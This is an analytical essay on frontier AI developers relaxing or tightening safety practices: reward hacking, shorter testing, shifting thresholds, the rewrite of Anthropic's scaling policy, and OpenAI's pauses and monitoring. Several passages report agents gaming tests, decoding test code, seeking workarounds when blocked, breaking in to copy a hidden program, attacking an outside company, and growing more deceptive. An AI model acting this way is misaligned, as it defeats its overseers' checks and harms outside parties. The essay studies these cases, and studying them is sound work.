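A developer might reply that it can control a flaw without fully explaining it. The basic cause of reward hacking is known, since training strengthens whatever earns a high score and cheating can earn one. Some remedies also work before anyone understands them well. In inoculation prompting, for example, developers tell a model during training that cheating is allowed. A model that then cheats is following instructions, so training does not teach it to defy them. Anthropic found that when models learned to cheat, they also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Inoculation prompting reduced this effect, though Rogero notes that the reasons are poorly understood and the method has gaps.

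*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that when researchers have looked closely at worrying model behavior, they have mostly found benign explanations. The post gives this as a reason to investigate, because a bad action alone does not show whether a model meant to cause harm.

The reply works well when the possible damage is small. Earlier in 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward that was meant to give the model a nerdy personality but also happened to favor answers that mentioned such creatures. Knowing the cause was useful, but OpenAI could have tolerated the habit without an explanation.

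Developers may know why models cheat, but nobody knows how far a model will go when the easy ways of cheating are closed. Rogero describes agents that went from searching for leaked answers to decoding a test's source code, and looked for workarounds when developers blocked their access. The agents at OpenAI went as far as attacking another company. NASA's engineers had the same kind of partial knowledge of the O-rings.

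OpenAI's success in patching the cases it has observed is only somewhat reassuring, for a similar reason. The most frequent kinds of cheating are likely to be found first, as the most frequent software faults were in Littlewood and Strigini's work, so the ones that remain may be rare and hard to predict.

Tolerating a model's flaw can also make the flaw worse. A model that cheats successfully in training earns a reward that makes it more likely to cheat again, whereas a shuttle's safe return did not make its O-rings more likely to erode on the next flight. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where it was stored, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI's later review found that agents probed their surroundings for such openings more often as one of the main model's training runs went on. A developer that lets minor cheating pass during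 training may therefore be teaching its models to cheat.

A developer can also know about a flaw and still fail to contain it. Anthropic had already described in its system cards the tendencies it later partly blamed for its models' intrusions, but describing them did not prevent the harm when someone left a test connected to the internet.

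## Relaxing the tests a model must pass

A developer can lose part of its safety margin when its pre-release tests get weaker, even if its models behave the same as before. It can give testers less time, accept weaker evidence for ruling out a risk, make the pass mark easier to meet, or publish its results late or not at all.

A developer can change a test without lowering the standard. Once every new model passes a test, it no longer helps rule out a danger, and dropping it loses little. The effect on the standard depends on whether the developer replaces the test with something at least as informative.

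### Less time for testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 had six months of testing, but testers had only days for the new model o3 (The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the change reckless, saying "This is when we should be more cautious, not less" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

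The sources also complained that OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them, but had done so only with older, less capable models. They further objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then kept developing them before release. Outsource Accelerator reports that a former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it "bad practice" to release a different model from the one tested.

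OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably overstates the cut, because GPT-4's six months included training it to refuse dangerous requests as well as testing it. But testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. A test lasting a few days could miss such a capability unless automation makes up for the lost time. OpenAI could check whether it does by running its current automated tests on GPT-4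 and seeing if they find those capabilities within days.

Anthropic has a little evidence on each side. When it tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, an automated review detected the model breaking a task's rules. Staff had found the same problem in Opus 4.5 by reading transcripts. But Anthropic used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to debug the software used to test the model itself, and warned that hurried teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand. It thought the risk was small for this model.

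Final testing may also be shorter because testing starts earlier. Anthropic tests versions of a model throughout training. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before internal use, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. A short final test is enough if it only has to confirm earlier results. A developer could support this explanation by publishing how much scores changed between the last fully tested checkpoint and the released model.

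Outside testers' access is easier to compare, although they do different kinds of work.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 1 week, with an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days, with an early version |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 1 week |
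| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days, including its final report |

Outside testing of the late-2026 models took between three days and two and a half weeks. These examples show no steady decline since the Financial Times story, but three days was too short for Apollo to draw a conclusion about Astra's alignment. The developers' own testing can take longer. OpenAI released Astra four weeks after concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level.

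A short window is especially risky when a developer changes its safeguards late. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the UK institute could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 after OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with them. OpenAI said that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, which may be true, but the public had only the company's statement to rely on.

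### Weaker evidence for a rule-out

Anthropic's case that its models cannot automate AI research shows how a developer's evidence can weaken as its models improve. The fear is that a model able to do researchers' work could speed up AI development until nobody could keep it safe. Until early 2026, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. To show that a model fell short of this, Anthropic relied on short research and programming tasks, since a model that failed most of them clearly could not do the whole job.

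In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached the pass marks. On one set of tasks it scored 0.604, and Anthropic could confidently rule out the threshold for scores below 0.6. Anthropic argued that the tasks were much shorter than a researcher's real work, which can involve weeks of poorly defined problems, so it also surveyed 18 staff who spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work. Most were chosen from the heaviest users of its coding tool.

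Under the standard Anthropic had set, this survey would support a rule-out only if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median estimate of how much it multiplied their productivity was below three. None of the 18 participants thought it could replace a junior researcher, and the median estimate was two.

By February 2026, most of the tasks were too easy for Opus 4.6. In one task, a model must make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set of tools. Anthropic now relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and called its case for a rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model".

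This survey was weaker than the previous one. Anthropic set no pass mark in advance. The survey asked whether the model, given three months of better tools, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Five of the 16 respondents said yes, including two who thought it already could. Anthropic contacted all five because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. Some had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, and the rest became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic therefore reported the result as 0 out of 16.

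Clearing up misunderstandings was reasonable, but Anthropic describes no similar conversations with the 11 who said no, and talking only to the other five could only lower the number of yes answers. Even an undisputed 0 out of 16 would be limited evidence, because by the calculation behind the rule of three, as many as 17% of similar staff might still say yes. The question was also worded so that the survey would have recorded no one saying yes even if all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher.

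Zvi Mowshowitz criticized this process in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*. Mowshowitz argued that if a model does very well on every test for an ability, the developer should either presume that the model has the ability or accept that it needed better tests. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic instead went ahead "on the basis of vibes". Mowshowitz still thought Anthropic had chosen the right level of safeguards for Opus 4.6, but did not trust the same process to give the right answer for a much stronger model.

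The criticism of the survey is sound, but Anthropic did partly act as though the model had the ability. Reaching the threshold required a level of security that was already in place and a written case that the risk from misaligned goals was acceptable. Anthropic prepared a sabotage risk report to meet the second requirement, so ruling out the ability on weak evidence saved the company little work. Passing the old tasks also did not show that a model could do a researcher's job, because Anthropic had designed them only to rule that ability out when a model failed.

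The evidence became harder to check with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after follow-up conversations, as they had before, but it didn't hold any. It also had a new threshold, which a model would reach by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers or by dramatically accelerating AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

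Anthropic based the new rule-out mainly on its daily use of the model. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety framework, judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic had also begun tracking progress across many benchmarks and found that its models were improving 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the starting point. It attributed the speed-up to human research but acknowledged that it could not publish much of the evidence.

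Staff now estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, a result that would probably have failed the standard set for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. Anthropic answers that research also depends on computing power for experiments, so making researchers more productive does not speed up progress by the same amount. This is a good reason to stop using productivity as a test, but doing so left the rule-out dependent largely on one official's judgment.

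The evidence had improved somewhat by September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had stopped running the old tasks and did not cite a staff survey as evidence. It still relied most on daily use, supported by the trend in capabilities and by internal measures that it mostly keeps secret. But it had also developed CoBench, a test in which a model receives a past copy of Anthropic's code, logs and messages and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

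CoBench is a better replacement for the old tasks than the surveys were, because its problems come from real work and Anthropic described the 85% mark in its August Risk Report, before it published the Mythos 5.1 result. However, another AI model grades the answers, outsiders cannot easily repeat a test built on private records, and finding faults is only part of research. METR's separate testing provides a partial check. METR tentatively concluded that the model was not capable enough to fully automate AI research or drastically accelerate it, but did not try to verify Anthropic's own threshold.

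### Moving the pass mark

Anthropic also changed its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026, a model reached it if it could significantly help people such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that on a "very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already did this, since they made such teams more productive in general. It said it had meant much greater help, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the wording. By September, the threshold required a model to substitute for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to making new weapons.

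Some evidence supports this explanation. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had described raising a team of entry-level biologists almost to the level of a world-class state weapons program, so the demanding interpretation was not new. A threshold that nearly every useful model meets also would not help much in identifying which models need stronger safeguards. But Anthropic made the change after models had met the literal wording, much as NASA officials decided that a cracked turbine blade had not failed until it broke.

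The new wording still leaves room for dispute. No expert who tested Mythos 5.1 rated it as highly as a world-leading specialist. In another exercise, five teams, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using AI, planned a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the others', and the best team without a specialist beat one of those two teams on every measure. This suggests the model can replace some scarce expertise, at least in planning a defense. Anthropic decided the model was below the threshold because it rarely had original ideas and often showed poor strategic judgment. The company still gave Mythos 5.1 stronger biology safeguards than its weaker models.

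OpenAI's standard is harder to compare over time. In 2024, OpenAI said it would not release a model rated above "Medium" risk until safeguards brought the risk back down to Medium. In September 2026, it released Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, with restrictions such as refusing to write working demonstrations of attacks (The Next Web, 2026). The old rule applied to the risk after safeguards, whereas the Critical level is based on what Astra can do without them. OpenAI could show whether its standard had fallen by rating the restricted version of Astra on the old scale.

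### Missing and late reports

In 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI each released a model without publishing a safety report at launch. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling the first version experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

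OpenAI's explanation could be valid, because a model that adds little to an earlier one may need fewer new tests. Anthropic likewise says it may omit some of its most demanding tests for models that do not advance the frontier. A developer claiming such an exemption should compare the new model with the last one it fully tested, not just the previous one, so that small improvements do not add up unnoticed. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" in Opus 4.6's results on a set of biology questions, and declined to treat those results as strong evidence for a rule-out.

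Google's explanation is weaker, because calling a model experimental does not reduce the harm it can do once the public can use it. The delay would matter less if Google had finished its tests before the release and only the write-up was late. Google could show this with dated test results. The same evidence would help xAI, but its delay is harder to excuse because it had promised to share evaluation results.

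Reporting has since improved in at least some companies. OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of release, and Anthropic now publishes a card with each major model. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. But OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 did not cover the Pro version. Anthropic prepared a sabotage report for Opus 4.6 because its rule-out was so uncertain, and published the report only after releasing the model.

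## Weakening written safety commitments

A test protects people only if the developer acts on a bad result. Developers promise to act in their safety frameworks, and several have since rewritten those promises. Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to follow because the company has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy and logs the changes between them.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

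Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes version 1.0 of the policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, as a promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This was the company's pause commitment. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. It also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below.

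Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the pause commitment but loosened the rules for testing. Anthropic had promised to test whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and to leave a sixfold buffer before any danger. If a danger appears at 100 units of effective compute, tests with this buffer should raise an alarm from about 17 units onward, so a company that tests at 5, 20 and 80 units gets its alarm at 20. Without the buffer, the company finds nothing at 80, and its next test comes at 320, when the model is far past the point where the danger appeared.

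Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates because it could not predict a model's abilities precisely enough. It admitted in its log of changes to the policy that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic also finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the deadline to six months. In both cases, the company changed the rule to fit what it was already doing. The three-day delay hardly matters, and Anthropic had a good reason to prefer thorough tests to frequent ones. Losing the buffer matters more, and Anthropic conceded that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

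In version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. According to the changelog in version 3.4 (2026), the promise added needless complexity because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This may be more practical, but it gives up the old promise's main benefit, which was to settle the standard before a model came close to it. In its public log, Anthropic calls the revision minor and does not mention the dropped promise, so a reader would have had to find it in the policy's own changelog.

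Version 2.2 followed on May 14, 2025, and no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees, from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than through a theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This is a reasonable argument about the danger, but Anthropic adopted it just as the stricter requirement was about to apply, in the same month that it first activated ASL-3.

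### What happened to the pause commitment

Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* on February 24, 2026. In the new version, 3.0, the company presents its strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

It still promises to delay in some situations, but only for a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research. The table compares the old and new promises for such a model.

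| Situation | Promise before version 3.0 | Promise since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Stop unless safeguards are adequate | Delay until there is a strong case for safety, or until the lead is gone |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Stop unless safeguards are adequate | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match theirs |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Stop unless safeguards are adequate | No promise to delay |

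A footnote in version 2.0 already allowed an exception to the old promise. Anthropic could lower its requirements if a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. The rewrite turned this exception into the general rule. The change matters most in the third situation, which had not yet arisen but which Anthropic considered likely enough to prepare for.

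Anthropic kept one firm promise, to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. For the rest, it introduced two kinds of public document. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it assesses the danger from its models and explains why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic's case for continuing depends heavily on the risks its rivals impose anyway, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

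Later versions strengthened some parts of the new policy and weakened others. In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. The policy now says that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but doesn't promise that it will. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to approve outside reviewers and to request reviews. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

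Version 3.4, from July, guarantees a fully unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, down from all staff with regular clearance. It also changed the threshold for automated AI research. If AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace without help from AI, and AI restores the old pace, then AI has doubled the speed of research. But Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because progress is no faster than before. This is defensible because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach.

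### The new policy's first hard case

Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the November 10 filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The company did not think any current model met the threshold by itself.

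In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluator METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling the threshold required. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then.

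The old promise would have required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards in place or stop. Under the new one, the company plans to keep and analyze records of all its critical AI development, research stronger security, and systematically examine its models' alignment and publish the findings, with outside review. These are substantial precautions, but Anthropic can continue while it works on them. The rewrite therefore had practical consequences, although nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the old policy would have led to a pause. The company might have judged its safeguards adequate or used the exception for careless rivals.

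Anthropic may change the policy again by adding a restriction. In the November 2 filing, it said it was considering a revision to keep humans in control of developing frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report. As of December 2, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current.

### Rivals' conduct in other frameworks

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion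 as a severe risk and left it to its ordinary usage rules.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's change in one way, because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous model. Anthropic withdrew its general promise before any rival had done so. But OpenAI's last condition only requires it to be more protective than the rival, which is a weak requirement if the rival's safeguards are very poor.

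Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some safeguards are much less effective unless the whole industry uses them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not list conditions it would have to meet first.

In its first framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached a critical level of risk if the company could not reduce the risk. But a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that gave the same help as a rival's might therefore not count, so Meta's promise depended from the beginning on what competitors' models could do.

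The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, found in its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index that four companies had weakened or voided pledges to pause. For the index, a panel of outside experts grades each company using evidence the institute gathers. The finding shows that Anthropic's change was not isolated. However, the count does not measure how much protection each change removed, and dropping a pledge with many exceptions removes less protection than dropping a firm one.

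The institute also advocates limits on AI development. In 2023 it organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in 2025 it organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. This gives the institute a reason to treat a weakened pause pledge as especially serious. Readers can easily check the changes because the companies publish their frameworks.

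### The case for version 3.0

Anthropic and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defend the new policy with one argument about competition and two about what the company learned from its earlier policy.

The argument about competition is that, because the total danger depends on every developer, a careful company that pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace. The company that paused also loses its ability to do safety research on leading models and its influence over what others do.

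A pause by a careful developer could make the world less safe, but only if it increases the risk from rivals by more than the risk it removes. Suppose a careful developer adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival adds 7, for a total of about 10%. If the careful developer pauses and the rival's contribution stays the same, the total falls to 7%. The total rises only if the pause pushes the rival's contribution above 10 points, for example because the rival no longer benefits from the careful company's safety research. Anthropic gives no estimate of this effect in its policy. The effect probably also depends on the length of the pause, since a company that stops for a month loses much less influence than one that stops for two years.

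Anthropic adds that a single company may be unable to provide the safeguards that future models need. Its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026) cites a report by the research organization RAND, which concluded that protecting models from theft by the most capable states in their top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. If so, a strict promise could have forced Anthropic to pause indefinitely. Anthropic could have avoided that by defining its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would betray the purpose of the policy and chose instead to say openly what it could not promise.

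Williams and Freund of GovAI partly accept this reasoning. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. But they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Karnofsky also argues that rigid early rules distorted the company's judgment. Anthropic reports that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. A fixed rule forces a yes-or-no answer in such a case, and the company has a reason to prefer no.

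This argument supports flexible tests, but it is a weak reason to drop the pause commitment. In version 2.0, Anthropic had already stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and begun to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. That version still included its promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards, which shows that a company can make its tests more flexible without giving up the promise.

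The last argument is that public goals and Risk Reports do more good than the old commitments. Some evidence supports this. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October, almost three months early. Anthropic assessed its own success, but the goal was specific enough that a failure would have been hard to hide.

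The Risk Reports have also let outsiders disagree with the company in public. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing. The reports are less useful when Anthropic keeps the main evidence secret. METR notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

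Even an excellent report on how dangerous a model is does not replace a pause commitment, which determines what the company will do about the danger. Anthropic could have published the reports and kept the commitment.

### What the critics object to

Critics including Zvi Mowshowitz and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, object that people relied on the old promise. Someone might have joined Anthropic, or defended it against calls for regulation, because they thought it would stop if its safeguards fell behind. Karnofsky replied that the company had always been free to revise the policy. This does not fully answer the objection, because people can reasonably rely on a promise even if its author can change it.

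Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, provides some indirect evidence that people relied on such promises. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He does not say how many had the pause commitment in mind. But a company that benefits from a reputation for caution owes people a clear explanation when it gives up one of the promises behind that reputation. Anthropic explained the 2026 change at length but did not do the same for the promise it dropped in version 2.1.

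The critics also argue that a rule is no constraint if a company can rewrite it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic answers that it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it was not escaping a rule that already applied. That is true, but the rule was getting closer to applying. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its lower threshold for automated research. It already had most of the safeguards for that threshold, but those for the next one would have been much harder to provide.

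The objection is still too strong. Anthropic says it developed better classifiers to comply with its ASL-3 standard, so the policy did affect its behavior when compliance was difficult but possible. A company that wants to rewrite such a rule also has to persuade its board and defend the change in public. The old policy was therefore a real constraint when compliance required a moderate sacrifice, but not when it required a very large one, which is when a pause commitment matters most.

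In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects more broadly to Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices spread to its rivals. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic also speeds up the race toward superintelligence, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". The defense of version 3.0 has a problem even if that second claim is wrong. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy. If its example is that influential, weakening a promise may lead others to weaken theirs, and the argument about careless rivals has to account for that risk.

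### Less danger, or a precaution a company cannot afford alone

A developer can drop a precaution because the danger turns out to be smaller than it thought, or because keeping the precaution would leave it behind while its rivals continue. Only the first reason reflects something learned about the danger, though people often treat the two as the same. A driver who speeds up because a truck is too close behind has not learned that the road is safer, even if speeding up is the best choice.

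One way to separate the claims is to ask whether the company would still drop the precaution if all its rivals kept it. Anthropic presumably would still have excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard, because it argued that they added little to the risk. It presumably would also have changed its rule on models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic had treated this ability as a reason for ASL-3 safeguards, but in version 2.0 it decided that the level it had first considered was not dangerous enough to need them. Both decisions rest on claims about danger, and better evidence could prove either claim wrong.

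The pause commitment fails this test. Anthropic still recommends the stricter safeguards for the whole industry, and promises to match its rivals if they all adopt strong ones. Its leaders are no less worried than before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must slow down so that their work on preventing harm can keep up. Version 3.0 therefore does not reflect calibrated learning about how dangerous the models are. Anthropic did learn other things, including that governments were slow to act and that tests were often ambiguous, and these lessons could still make its choice reasonable.

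OpenAI's clause mixes the two claims. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, OpenAI's own release may add less danger than it otherwise would. But the total danger has gone up, and calling the release safer would hide the increase.

A company's own decisions also affect how much caution it can afford. Anthropic promised to plan its finances so that it could survive a pause, but later removed that promise. By October 2026, it had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Commitments like these make a long pause more expensive, so a company can gradually make a precaution unaffordable and then cite the cost as a reason to drop it.

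Short delays seem to be possible even now. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no rival had agreed to do the same (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Both positions can be right, but then a company has to say how long a delay it could accept, not just that it can't pause.

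Whether a precaution should return depends on why the company dropped it. A precaution against an exaggerated danger can stay off, but one that the company merely couldn't sustain alone should return when rivals adopt it or a law requires it. Until then, the company is accepting a risk it would prefer to avoid. Staff who join later may know only the weaker rule and assume that nobody needed the stronger one. Anthropic's policy offers some protection against this by requiring each Risk Report to discuss, where relevant, whether the company meets the standard it recommends for the whole industry.

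## Tightened precautions as evidence against drift

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026. Six weeks later it withheld its most capable model from the public, and by October OpenAI had twice paused training of its own most capable model. A company can act more cautiously than it has promised to, so a critic who looks only at weakened commitments will miss evidence against drift.

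The best evidence against drift is a developer applying stronger safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger, even though no one has shown that the danger is real. Before Challenger's launch, NASA instead expected engineers to prove that launching was unsafe.

### Acting on a danger that nobody had proved

Anthropic took the clearest step of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 standard. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed these safeguards, but Anthropic began preparing them because it expected that a later model might. It applied them to Opus 4 even though it had "not yet determined" whether that model needed them.

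Anthropic's precautions cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Classifiers trained on artificial examples check each conversation as it happens and block a narrow range of answers. Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and a cap on outgoing data makes a file that large slow to steal, which gives staff time to notice. Anthropic expected a moderate increase in computing costs and some wrongly blocked questions.

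OpenAI took similar steps as its models approached the High threshold in its own framework. In June 2025, concerned about biological risks, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it says it has strengthened its protections against malicious hacking with each launch since.

### Holding back Mythos Preview

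On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities" in the system card. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, 2026). Under Project Glasswing, about 50 organizations used the model to find flaws in their own software before attackers had a model as capable. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

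A restricted release can be expensive. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, points out that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a four-week delay uses up almost a quarter of it.

Anthropic's sacrifice was partial. It subsidized the project with $100 million in credits, according to the website mythos.one, but set prices for participants of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (Anthropic). Calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity, as OpenAI's critics had said about GPT-2.

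### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI took its most disruptive steps after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. It immediately stopped running frontier models on research tasks that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside experts put the computing cost of the investigation alone at $4 million to $15 million.

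OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and left some training and testing with tools unmonitored. Outside testers found gaps in the monitoring that OpenAI was using in July. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

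The 30-minute rule requires whoever wants to continue a run to justify doing so. On June 27, staff had seen agents moving through OpenAI's network and advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI delayed Astra for a separate reason. It could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing work on its own model for this reason. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

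OpenAI used some of the time to build a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test that had led to the intrusion. A model could either work on its task or attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement on a known problem, but Astra still attacked outside parties in the UK AI Security Institute's exercises.

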